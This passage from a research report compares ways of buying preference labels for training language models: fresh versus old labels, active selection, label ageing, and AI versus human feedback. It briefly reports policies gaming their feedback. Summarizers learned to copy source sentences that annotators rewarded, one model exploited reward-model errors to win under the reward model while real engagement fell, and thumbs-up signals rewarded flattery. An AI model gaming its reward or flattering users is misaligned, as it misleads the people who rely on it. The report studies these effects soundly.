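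One study used an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to relabel four public datasets, then compared offline and online policies trained with the same loss function. The offline policies learned directly from these labels. For the online policies, a smaller preference model learned from the same labels and then judged the policies' new responses. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best results beat the offline policies' best on all four datasets, even though the researchers tried many settings for the offline policies and only one for the online ones.

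A policy seems to learn most from pairs of responses it might plausibly have written itself. To test whether online training does better because it sees a wider range of responses, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy saw exactly the same responses and judgments, but in most cases it did little better than one trained on the original dataset. Giving the offline policy higher-quality responses, written by fully trained online policies, didn't close the gap with online training either. It did help to have at least one response in each pair come from the model at the start of training.

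In the theory, a dataset that covers good responses is enough to learn from, but in this experiment the order in which the policy saw them also mattered. This result partly depends on the training method. When the researchers simply trained the policy to imitate the winning response in each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. The gap between shuffled and online data also narrowed with larger policies on two of the three tasks where they tested this.

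A laboratory that runs DPO on old labels should therefore try fitting a reward model to those labels and using it to train on new responses before buying more labels. The offline baseline in Asghari and colleagues' experiment already did this, so their tenfold gain is in addition to the gain that Tang and colleagues found.

### Returns to more data

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou and colleagues found that performance levelled off when they trained the policy on more prompts, over 200,000 in all, while the reward model stayed fixed. The reward kept rising, but scores on mathematics and coding tests improved quickly and then barely moved. More prompts contain no new human judgment, so this result shows the limits of the reward model and is little evidence about the value of labels. Asghari and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that RLHF gains little from more preference data, which is a loose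 summary.

Their test of reward-model data was more encouraging. They trained reward models on solutions to up to 11,000 mathematics questions, with 5 to 40 solutions each. The models got better at picking the best of several new answers as the training data grew. For a dataset of a given size, more questions with fewer solutions each worked better than the reverse. With 40 solutions per question, improvement was nearly linear in the number of questions.

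These labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so they contained little of the disagreement that affects human preferences. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, policies trained with a 32-billion-parameter reward model did worse than those trained with a 9-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model learned the noise in people's choices. The evidence supports spreading new labels over many different prompts, but the size of the gain for chat is uncertain.

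More prompts can even hurt performance. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a method for selecting training prompts and found that performance fell when the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. The paper attributes this to a shortage of good prompts. A laboratory buying fresh labels also needs good new prompts.

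In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO on 10,000 offline pairs, then on up to 10,000 pairs of its own responses. This experiment comes closest to the invented laboratory's situation, because it added online data after offline training. An AI judge compared the model's answers with those of GPT-3.5 on a modified version of Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests.

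| Training data | Arena-Hard win rate | Average on knowledge and reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond instruction training | 8.8% | 54.67 |
| 10,000 offline pairs | 12.7% | 55.31 |
| 100,000 offline pairs | 14.9% | 55.96 |
| 10,000 offline + 5,000 online | 13.4% | 55.31 |
| 10,000 offline + 10,000 online | 14.6% | 55.32 |

On Arena-Hard, 20,000 pairs did nearly as well as 100,000, though this result is imprecise because each win rate is based on 500 requests and has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The online pairs added almost nothing on the knowledge and reasoning tests.

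The saving would shrink further with human annotators. An AI ranker made each online pair by choosing the best and worst of five responses. Even a person who made no mistakes might need six comparisons to find both, so 10,000 pairs could take 60,000 human judgments, bringing the total to 70,000 labels against 100,000. Papers that use AI judges often report the number of training pairs rather than the number of judgments, which is what a laboratory pays for.

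Yu and colleagues also found that offline training levelled off quickly with a fixed dataset, and that larger datasets let it improve for longer. The best penalty strength stayed about the same as the dataset grew, which seems to conflict with the case for loosening the penalty. But a policy that trains for longer under the same penalty moves further from its starting point, so the extra training may have had the same effect as a looser penalty.

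### Choosing which comparisons to buy

Choosing informative comparisons to label is called active learning. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on it reported label savings of 2 to 5 times, with a narrower range of prompts. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports similar or better results with as little as one-sixth of the labels. Its two new selection methods favor pairs in which one response seems likely to be much better than the other.

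*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) found almost no benefit from selecting prompts and response pairs by uncertainty and reward difference instead of at random. The experiments trained models with up to 7 billion parameters using online DPO. The selective method chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain and pairs with a large difference in implied reward. Several AI judges, from small reward models to GPT-5, supplied the labels. Win rates were about the same for both methods, and with some judges random selection did better.

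Different baselines probably explain some of this conflict. *ActiveUltraFeedback* measures its savings against static datasets. Oh and colleagues gave both conditions fresh responses from the current model, so their test isolates the effect of selection. They suggest that these responses are already informative enough for the model to learn a lot from a random pair.

Their selection rule also differed from the one in the DeepMind experiment. A large difference in implied reward often means that the policy already strongly favors one response, whereas high variance among heads means that the reward model is uncertain which is better. They acknowledge that their finding that selection is useless may hold only for the rule they tested. But Gleave and Irving's earlier experiment with reward-model ensembles also found that choosing uncertain examples did no better than choosing at random, so the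 DeepMind result needs replication.

Active selection did have one benefit in Oh and colleagues' experiments. With a small Gemma model trained for harmlessness, some runs with random selection collapsed and lost about 10 points on general tests on average, while actively selected pairs kept performance steady. Selection also made each cycle about 20 times slower. This slowdown is a strong objection when an AI judge makes labels for a cent or two each. It matters much less with human labels, which usually cost far more than the computing, as *ActiveDPO* (2025) points out.

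Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change how the policy learns instead of filtering its responses. Their method, DEPO, describes each pair by a vector ψ, the difference between the language model's internal representations of the two responses. A matrix V adds up these vectors' outer products over all past comparisons. The bonus for a new pair is proportional to

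√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

The bonus is large when ψ points in a direction that past comparisons have rarely covered. If 100 past comparisons point in one direction and only one in another, a new pair in the rare direction gets a bonus about 10 times as large as a new pair in the common one.

The bonus enters the training objective through a sigmoid curve, which is steepest in the middle, so it has the most effect on responses the policy has already made unlikely. At −3 on the curve, the slope is about 0.05, so training does little to make the policy try such a response again. A bonus of 2 moves the response to −1, where the slope is about 0.20. This makes the policy more likely to try the response again before training rules it out on little evidence.

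DEPO's gains over ordinary online DPO were small. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its win rate over the starting model was 74.1% on prompts like those in training, against 72.5% for DPO. On general prompts, it was 92.8% against 91.2%. DPO had gained 5.9 and 4.1 points in its third round, so less than one more round of ordinary labels would probably have made up the difference. DEPO's lead was larger on programming, where it solved 18.8% of medium-difficulty problems and DPO solved 14.5%. The feedback for programming came from running the programs on test cases, while the rest came from a reward model.

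In one of their side experiments, collecting labels on two responses from the current policy worked better than pairing a response from the previous round's policy with one from the original model. The researchers suggest that the mixed pairs were too easy to judge because the newer response was usually better.

### Tests with real annotators

Few of these experiments paid people for labels. *ActiveDPO*, for example, used a reward model to avoid paying for annotation at every iteration, since each update produces responses that nobody has judged. The experiments that did use people found smaller or less reliable gains.

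Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran the most direct comparison. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, on labels from Scale AI's workers, who picked the best of four responses. For summarization, they collected 60,000 labels either all on the original model's output or continuously as the policy changed. Three people then judged summaries of 1,024 texts from each dataset, and the majority preferred the online model's summary 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.)

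Online and offline labels worked equally well for continuing a story in a happy or a vividly descriptive style. The task was so easy that 5,000 labels were about as good as 20,000. Fresh labels seem to matter more when good performance requires the policy to move far from where it started.

The summarization result is encouraging but noisy. In the same experiments, a model trained on 60,000 Reddit labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. More labels should not make a model worse, so luck in training can apparently shift a result by 10 points or more. Models trained with online labels won by slightly more than 10 points on two datasets. Ziegler and colleagues also warn that their gap on an automatic measure of summary quality could be largely noise, which they couldn't check because repeating runs with human labels was too expensive.

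Collecting labels online also made quality harder to control. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. The online summarization models copied whole sentences from the source, apparently because workers could judge accuracy quickly by checking for copying. The team did not notice this during training and concluded that collecting labels in batches would be better.

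Larger batches may lose little of the benefit of fresh labels. In the simulation, labels arrive instantly, but people who took a day to return each batch of 64 would need more than ten months for 20,000 labels. Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for workers, so some labels were for samples from a slightly older policy. This is probably harmless, since Tang and colleagues found that shuffling online data had an effect only when the shuffling was heavy.

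The evidence for active selection is weaker with people than with simulators. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced asking people about the pairs on which an ensemble's predictions vary most. Contractors compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and video games, and a few hours of comparisons were enough to train the systems. But when the team tested the method with individual parts removed, choosing pairs this way turned out to make performance worse on some tasks.

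*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a sharper contrast between simulated and real labels. With simulated labels, its active method matched or beat the alternatives on most control tasks. With crowdworkers' labels, active selection did not beat random selection for any method tested. The researchers suspect that the crowdworkers wanted different things, which a single reward function could not represent. Such disagreement would mislead a selection rule, because the model could stay uncertain about a pair no matter how many labels it received. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, four selection strategies also did not reliably beat random sampling when people labelled TikTok comments, though classifying comments is a different task from comparing responses.

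These results make fresh responses a safer purchase than clever selection. With human annotators, a two- to fivefold saving over offline labels seems reasonable to assume for planning, and tenfold seems optimistic. These estimates are a judgment, since nobody has measured the ratio with paid annotators on a current model.

The invented laboratory could measure the gain from fresh labels with a pilot. Starting from the policy trained on all 200,000 old labels, it could run three continuations of equal length: one with no new labels, one with 5,000 fresh labels on random pairs, and one with 5,000 on the pairs with the highest variance. The first run is needed because further training alone might improve the model. People would then compare each result with the starting policy. If 5,000 fresh labels improve on the run without new labels by as much as expanding the old dataset from 50,000 to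 200,000 labels improved the policy, they are worth at least 150,000 more old ones. Comparing the two runs with fresh labels would show whether selecting high-variance pairs helps with the laboratory's own annotators.

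## How quickly old labels lose their value

The invented laboratory's 200,000 comparisons all describe an earlier model's responses, so the case for fresh labels depends partly on how much value the old ones retain. Published evidence doesn't give a single rate of decline, and rough estimates based on two 2026 papers differ. In one, the value of old labels seems to fall to between a quarter and a half of its original level within months, while in the other, old labels typically keep about 85% of their value.

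### Three ways a label ages

Suppose that two years ago a person compared two summaries of a news article and chose the one without factual errors. This label can lose value in three ways:

- **The policy writes different responses.** If the current model rarely makes factual errors, the label is still correct, but it gives no help in choosing between two accurate summaries.
- **The prompts change.** Users who once wanted summaries of articles may now want a comparison of ten contracts.
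- **Standards change.** The laboratory may rewrite its guidelines to favor shorter summaries, or people's tastes may shift. Today's annotators might then choose the other response.

Old labels cover new responses and new prompts poorly, but they remain true, so keeping them does little harm. If standards change, some old labels become false, and a reward model trained on them learns the wrong preference.

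### Meta's reward models on later data

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 generations of a chat model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In late 2024, the team trained four reward models, each on all the comparisons collected up to a certain date, and tested each on four batches of data. For the results below, annotators read an existing conversation and compared possible final responses.

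| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Guessing is right 50% of the time, so a model's edge is its accuracy above 50%. On the October batch, the September model had an edge of 7.2 points, and the October model, which had trained on that batch, had an edge of 22.1. The older model therefore kept 33% of the newer model's edge. In the other five pairings of an older model with a later batch, the older model kept 23% to 31% in four cases and 49% in the fifth. When annotators instead chatted with the character and judged each reply, older models kept 0% to 27%.

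The September model did no worse on data from three months later than on data from one month later, so the loss came all at once, and a half-life would describe it poorly.

These figures exaggerate ageing if Meta tested the models on examples they had trained on. The paper mentions an evaluation set but never states that the comparisons behind the 74.2% were held out of training. Another experiment in the paper gives some reason to doubt that they were. Three annotators judged each of a set of pairs from user traffic, and the team split the pairs before training new reward models on them. These models agreed with a single annotator's choice only about 60% of the time. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the models matched their choice 71% to 73% of the time, but a baseline without this training already reached 67%. An untrained reward model would score about 50%, so the baseline had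 presumably learned from earlier preference data. If so, it kept 75% to 80% of the new models' advantage over chance, and the earlier estimate of a quarter is probably too pessimistic.

Each batch followed the release of a new chat model by two to five weeks. The prompts came from recent user traffic, and between the first two batches the model began adding images to conversations unprompted. Meta kept its annotation guidelines nearly constant, so the table mostly reflects changes in the responses and prompts, but it doesn't separate their effects.

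A test on live users suggests that old prompts alone make training less effective. Starting from the same model, Nie and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on prompts from conversations with either the latest model or earlier versions. The recent prompts increased engagement per active user by 10.6% and the breadth of engagement across users by 1.6%. Each prompt included the conversation so far, however, so the old prompts also contained old models' replies, whose style a policy tends to copy. A laboratory can refresh its prompts without buying any labels.

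Meta's target was engagement, which is different from alignment because people may keep talking to a character that flatters or misleads them. The team found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and that this made the signal unsafe to optimize directly. Labels of engagement may also lose their value unusually fast, since a catchphrase can be charming once and tiresome after a month. Labels of factual accuracy could last longer.

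### Judges trained on weaker models' answers

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of new responses. They trained AI judges to pick the correct answer from a pair, mainly on olympiad-style mathematics questions. Nine language models answered each question 20 times. The four older or smaller models were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the five stronger, mostly newer models were right 42% to 50% of the time. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so a judge could not rely on differences in style between models.

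The team built two training sets of 70,000 pairs each from the same questions, one with weaker models' answers and one with stronger models' answers. It then fine-tuned three judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters, using three methods for each. A judgment counted as correct only if the judge chose the right answer whichever order the two answers were shown in.

On mathematics questions, judges trained on weaker models' answers were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on stronger models' answers. On multiple-choice questions from 14 subject areas, they lost 0.1 to 1.8 points. The stronger models' answers may have been harder to judge, because untrained judges also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on the mathematics questions, and the average loss there was about 3.5 points with or without training. The paper instead treats the trained judges' losses as a failure to keep up with newer models.

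Comparing two judges on the same answers avoids this problem. On stronger models' answers, judges retrained on such answers were more accurate than judges trained on weaker models' answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points in mathematics and 1.3 to 4.4 points on the multiple-choice questions. The largest judge, for example, scored 38.0% before training, 65.4% after DPO on weaker answers and 69.7% after DPO on stronger ones. Training on the old labels therefore achieved 86% of the gain from training on the new ones. Across the nine mathematics judges, this share ranged from 47% to 98%, and it was at least 76% for all but one.

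This result is much better than Meta's table suggests, partly because a correct answer stays correct whatever people's tastes are, and both training sets covered the same questions. New questions reduced accuracy at least as much as new responses did. Judges were up to 10.2 points less accurate on unfamiliar questions than on new answers to questions from their training set, with an average loss of about 5 points. Some of this loss may come from judges memorizing answers, which would matter less for open-ended requests, but it is still another reason to spread fresh labels over new prompts.

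Labels on newer responses also worked well for judging older ones. On weaker models' mathematics answers, judges trained on stronger models' answers scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on the weaker models' own answers. A laboratory that replaced its old labels with an equal number of fresh ones would therefore lose little performance on older responses, but doing so would cost the invented laboratory its entire $260,000.

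The team also tried continuing to train the old judges on the newer answers. According to the paper, this nearly eliminated the advantage of retraining from scratch for two of the three judges. Its own accuracy figures contradict this:

| Judge | Old judge | Old judge, trained further | Trained from scratch on newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
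| Ministral, 8 billion | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The near-zero numbers in the paper match the difference between the first two columns, so they show how little the extra training achieved. The comparison is somewhat unfair to continual training, which made one pass over the newer answers while training from scratch made three. Continual training also used a penalty ten times as strong, although a weaker penalty helped only the Llama judge and hurt the other two. A laboratory that has new labels should at least try retraining its reward model from scratch.

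### Down-weighting old labels

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, compare a learned reward to an imperfect sensor that can go stale. They note that a KL penalty limits how far a policy drifts but does not repair the reward. One remedy they describe is to give stale preferences exponentially less weight, as Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) do in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. Their method multiplies each comparison's term in the DPO loss by

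γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the current time step, t is the step when the person made the choice, and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a label from the previous step has full weight, one from 14 steps before that has about half, and one from 50 steps before has 8%.

Son and colleagues simulated a change in preferences by spreading 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps and labeling the earlier steps with one reward model and the later steps with another. Down-weighting older comparisons improved accuracy on current preferences by as much as 20 points over ordinary DPO when the change was recent and reversed most of the labels. When preferences shifted gradually, the gain was about 10 points. When they didn't change, the two methods did equally well.

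Ordinary DPO can tolerate many outdated labels because it learns the standard that most labels support. If half the labels are old and the new standard reverses 70% of those, only 35% of the dataset is wrong. If 80% are old and the new standard reverses 90% of them, 72% is wrong, and the model learns the old standard. A typical revision of annotation guidelines would reverse far fewer labels, so the 20-point gain is an extreme case.

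Down-weighting also discards information. If the invented laboratory had collected its 200,000 labels in 100 equal weekly batches, γ = 0.95 would reduce their effective sample size to about 77,000. Down-weighting is therefore a poor choice if the labels are still true and only the responses have changed. It also assumes a gradual decline, whereas the loss in Meta's table is sudden.

In theory, too, drifting preferences make error harder to reduce. In Son and colleagues' bound, the error shrinks like n^(−1/4) for n labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times when preferences are fixed. Choosing the best γ requires the laboratory to know in advance how much preferences have drifted. The analysis also assumes that the prompts and the reference policy don't change.

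When a laboratory changes its own guidelines, it knows when the change happened and which rule changed, so it can remove or relabel the affected comparisons and keep the rest at full weight. For instance, a team at Meta adjusted its guidelines and data after one of its models began overusing emojis. In a case like that, the suspect labels are mainly those on old pairs in which one response had many more emojis than the other.

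### Mixing old labels with new ones

If standards have not changed, pooling old and new labels is a sensible default. Wolf and colleagues got their best results this way. Their worst results came from sampling some labels from each round to keep the total constant while also continuing each round from the previous policy. Old labels seem to help when added to new ones, but they shouldn't replace them. The drawback of pooling is that the reward model takes longer to train with every round.

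The experiment pooled at most about 4,000 comparisons, so the benefit may have come largely from having more data when data were scarce. The simulated annotator's standards also never changed. Meta's larger-scale results are reassuring, because adding later batches never reduced accuracy on an earlier batch by more than 2 points. Nie and colleagues attribute this to their consistent guidelines.

A large old dataset can still swamp a small new one. If the invented laboratory added 10,000 fresh labels to its 200,000 old ones, a training batch of 64 would contain only three fresh labels on average. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, propose an algorithm that sets the proportions directly. Each step works as follows:

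1. The current policy and a second sampling policy each respond to a new prompt, and a person picks the better response.
2. The algorithm adds this comparison to the online set and draws a chosen number of old comparisons at random.
3. It updates the policy with the DPO loss on both sets, plus a term that lowers the probability of responses the sampling policy already gives.

The extra term pushes the policy toward responses that neither the reference policy nor the old data cover well, and people then judge those responses. More of the labels therefore go to unfamiliar responses, though the algorithm doesn't select individual pairs for labeling.

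Bose and colleagues prove that combining old preference data with newly collected labels can take fewer samples than purely offline or purely online training. Old data can help even if they are too narrow to produce a good policy alone, because they reduce what the policy still has to explore. Suppose, for example, that a reward depends on 100 separate qualities and each takes 200 labels to learn. If the old data are enough to learn 90 of them, the laboratory needs 2,000 new labels, aimed at the other 10, instead of 20,000.

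The proof assumes that the same reward function produced the old and new labels, so it doesn't apply when labeling standards have changed. The algorithm also updates the policy after every comparison, so a lab with human annotators would need larger batches. The lab could still use a fixed share of old comparisons in each update, but it would have to find a good share by experiment.

### Testing the old reward model on current responses

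A laboratory can measure how far its own labels have aged by asking people to judge a few hundred pairs of current responses and checking how often the old reward model agrees. A low score alone is hard to interpret, because current responses may be harder to tell apart. Three sets of pairs help to separate the causes:

| Prompts | Responses | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | New judgments that often contradict the original labels suggest that standards have changed |
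| Old | Current | Lower reward-model accuracy than on the old responses suggests that the new responses are the problem |
| Current | Current | A further drop suggests that the new prompts are the problem |

The reward model must not have been trained on the old pairs, or the test would have the same weakness as Meta's table. If the laboratory has trained on all its labels, it can set some aside and refit the reward model without them. It should also score all three sets with a judge that was not trained on its labels, such as a public reward model. If that judge's accuracy falls as much as the reward model's, the current pairs are probably harder and the old labels may have lost very little value.

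A single person's judgment is a noisy measure of accuracy. In Meta's three-annotator experiment, training barely changed accuracy measured against one person's choice, but it raised accuracy by about 4 to 6 points on pairs where all three annotators agreed. With 400 pairs in each set and three votes on each pair, the test takes 3,600 judgments. At $1.30 each, they cost $4,680, which is less than 2% of the hypothetical laboratory's budget. For long answers, at $4.07 each, they cost about $14,700.

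If any two annotators agree 63% of the time, all three will agree on about 180 of the 400 pairs. The margin of error on each set is then about 7 points. The test would probably detect losses of 12 to 19 points, like those in Meta's table, but could easily miss a loss of 4 points.

Optimization can push a policy toward responses that exploit errors rare in ordinary text, so an old reward model that scores well may still be unsafe to optimize. Meta's twelfth model beat its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts, as scored by the reward model, yet engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team afterward recommended keeping this win rate below 65%, but that limit is doubtful because the fourteenth model reached 68.1% and was one of the most successful. The win rate on internal prompts may have been a better warning sign, since it was only 43.7% for the twelfth model and 57.3% for the fourteenth.

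The laboratory can also test directly whether the old labels are worth keeping. It could fit one reward model to the 5,000 randomly chosen fresh labels from its pilot and another to those labels plus the 200,000 old ones, then compare their accuracy on the current pairs. This needs only computing time. If the pooled model is no more accurate, the old labels add little, even if the old reward model still scores well above chance.

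## When AI feedback can replace human labels

When a laboratory changes its standards, it has to relabel the affected pairs. A language model can do this for about a cent a pair, so relabelling all of the invented laboratory's 200,000 old comparisons would cost roughly $2,000. The same model could also judge the current policy's responses as soon as they are generated. These labels are only useful, however, if the model's choices are close enough to people's.

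### The first AI labels

Researchers call training on such labels reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used it at Anthropic to train a less harmful assistant. They wrote 16 principles and had a language model compare the responses in each of 182,831 pairs, using one principle chosen at random. People still supplied the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. In the final test, crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained entirely on human labels. The human labels were at a disadvantage, though, because the people who made them had often rewarded evasive answers, while the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explain a refusal.

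*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) made a cleaner comparison by training the same small policy on the same pairs of responses, with either the original human labels or labels from Google's PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators preferred the AI-trained policy 50% of the time on summarization and 52% on helpful dialogue, which is a tie. On harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of its responses harmless, against 76% for the policy trained on human labels. According to Lambert, AI feedback later spread from preference labels to evaluation, and then to scoring responses against written criteria on tasks where a program can't check the answers.

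### What an AI label costs

| Task | AI label | Human label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summarization (2023) | $0.06 | $0.67 | 11 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, TikTok comments | $0.001 | $0.083 | about 80 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, summarization | $0.019 | $1.30 | 67 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | $0.010 | $1.30 | about 130 |

The last two AI prices include the cost of writing the responses, which is a tiny part of the total. For the helpfulness data, Banerjee and colleagues spent about $16 generating conversations and $1,053 judging them. Judging cost so much more because their judge voted 32 times on every pair. With a single vote, a pair would have cost about a twentieth of a cent.

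The extra votes probably helped little. On average, 92% of the votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority, so a single vote would usually have produced the same label. In a similar test, Lee and colleagues averaged the judgments from 16 sampled explanations, and agreement with people fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%.

A better judge is a more promising use of the money. When Lee and colleagues improved the judge's prompt, its agreement with people rose only from 76.1% to 78.0%, but human evaluators preferred the resulting policy's summaries 59% of the time. The size of the gain is uncertain because they compared only two policies, once. Still, a judge label at ten cents would cost one-thirteenth as much as a human label at $1.30.

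### Human and AI data on the same budget

Banerjee and colleagues tested what a fixed budget buys with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5). To make the AI data, they gave an 8-billion-parameter model a random persona and had it write a user's message or a Reddit-style post, followed by two candidate responses. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then chose the better response. The human data came from existing datasets: HelpSteer3, SHP and Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons for helpfulness, and TL;DR for summaries of Reddit posts. The human results for helpfulness below come from HelpSteer3, which worked best of the three helpfulness datasets.

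Each model first learned to imitate the chosen responses and then trained on the pairs with DPO. A third AI model, gpt-oss-20b, compared its answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers from the human datasets. The same budget bought very different amounts of data:

| Budget | Human pairs | AI pairs, helpfulness | AI pairs, summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,000 | 21,000 |
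| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

After the early gains from AI data levelled off, adding more sometimes made results worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget, while the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

Human data helped little at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best result from AI data only on helpfulness, and only for Llama and Qwen. On summarization, Llama won 59% of comparisons with human data and 72% with AI data. Small amounts of human data could also hurt. Qwen's win rate on summarization fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human examples, then rose to 53% after 12,000.

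### How far the result carries

The experiment is good evidence that AI data is the cheaper way to turn a raw model into a passable assistant. It is weaker evidence for the invented laboratory, which needs to improve a model that already follows instructions. All three models started as base models, and two of them could barely summarize. Much of the early gain may have come from learning to write a summary and stop. The AI grader had instructions to reject summaries that repeated themselves or ran longer than the post, so a model that learned to stop would have gained a lot.

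The two kinds of data also differed in their responses. The AI data used new responses from a fairly recent model, while the TL;DR summaries dated from 2020 or earlier. Each model imitated the chosen responses before DPO, so better responses would have helped it even if the labels had been no better. Lee and colleagues held the responses fixed and found a tie between AI and human labels, which suggests that the responses account for some of the AI data's advantage.

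Training on SHP, the Reddit comment dataset, did worse than no training. Banerjee and colleagues mainly blame its labels, but Lee and colleagues tried SHP with both human and AI labels, and neither produced a meaningful improvement after they corrected for length. So the comments themselves may be poor training material, whoever labels them.

The experiment also didn't include fresh human labels. A laboratory that bought 10,000 comparisons of its current model's responses might do better than one that reused 10,000 old comparisons. But AI judges can also evaluate fresh responses, and most of the evidence for fresh labels comes from simulated annotators that are AI models. In one of Lee and colleagues' variants, a language model scored every new response during training, so there was no reward model to become outdated. People preferred this variant's summaries to those from ordinary RLAIF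 with a judge of the same size 60% of the time.

The budget at which human data becomes competitive is also uncertain. The team tested no human budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, except for Qwen on summarization, so on helpfulness the crossing point for Llama and Qwen could be anywhere in that range. The generator and judge were both small by current standards, and stronger ones could move the crossing point much higher.

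### Why more AI labels stop helping

If an AI judge's mistakes were random, enough AI labels could replace human labels. Liu and colleagues found that AI judges working alone matched the study's human-verified labels on 63% of subjective pairs, while people without AI tools matched them on 76%. Under that assumption, by the earlier formula for noisy labels, an AI label would carry about 7% as much information as an error-free one, and a human label about 27%. At one cent per AI label and $1.30 per human label, AI labels would give about 30 times as much information per dollar.

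Those calculations fail because much of an AI judge's error is systematic. A judge that favors a confident tone keeps making that mistake however many pairs it labels. Majority voting removes random errors, so the mistakes that remain after 32 votes are mostly systematic. Banerjee and colleagues don't know how many remained, because they checked the model that graded the results against human judgments but didn't check the model that made the labels.

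Adding human labels may not correct these mistakes. In the $13,000 mixing test, spending 95% of the budget on human data and 5% on AI data buys 9,500 human pairs and about 64,000 AI pairs for helpfulness. Suppose a fifth of the data is a kind of pair that the AI judge always labels wrongly and people always label correctly. The pool then has 1,900 correct labels on such pairs and about 12,700 wrong ones, so the policy learns the mistake. Even if 99% of the budget goes to human data, the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones by about 2,500 to 2,000.

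In the actual test, Llama's win rate on summarization was between 52% and 56% for every mixture, lower than with either source alone. The human labels being outvoted would not explain why the mixtures did worse than AI data alone, so the clash between two styles of response may also have lowered the win rate.

### Using human labels to guide AI judges

Liu and colleagues used human labels to correct the AI labels instead of competing with them. Their material was 40 million public comparisons, nearly all with AI-written prompts or responses, and their aim was to train a family of reward models called Skywork-Reward-V2. The first stage repeats these steps eight times and produces about a million pairs:

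1. People verify a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. These are the "gold" labels.
2. A reward model trains on AI-labelled "silver" pairs, and the team tests it on the gold pairs.
3. For each gold pair that the reward model gets wrong, the system retrieves eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. It retrieves fewer for pairs the model gets right, down to one when the model is very confident.
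4. Several language models judge the retrieved pairs. Each prompt includes similar gold pairs with their human labels, as examples to follow.

The second stage filters the remaining public data automatically, using another reward model that the team trains on the gold labels alone. A pair stays if its original label agrees with this gold reward model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage. The team also tried reversing the labels of rejected pairs and returning those pairs to the data.

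In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the small starting set. Adding curated data kept helping, with the largest gains in the second stage. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

A separate test repeated the first stage without human guidance. The scores are averages on reward-model benchmarks after eight rounds:

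| Curation | Rejected pairs left out | Rejected pairs reversed and added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | not applicable |
| AI judges and reward model only | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Guided by human labels | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Reversing the labels on rejected pairs helped only with human guidance, because it depends on the filter correctly identifying wrong labels. In a sample, people agreed with 92% of the human-guided filter's reversals, but only 60% of those made by a pair of older reward models.

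The team also trained policies with the reward model, which is a useful check because benchmark scores don't perfectly predict how useful a reward model is in training. A Llama policy trained with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for the better of two earlier reward models. For a Qwen policy, the corresponding averages were 52.3 and 49.0.

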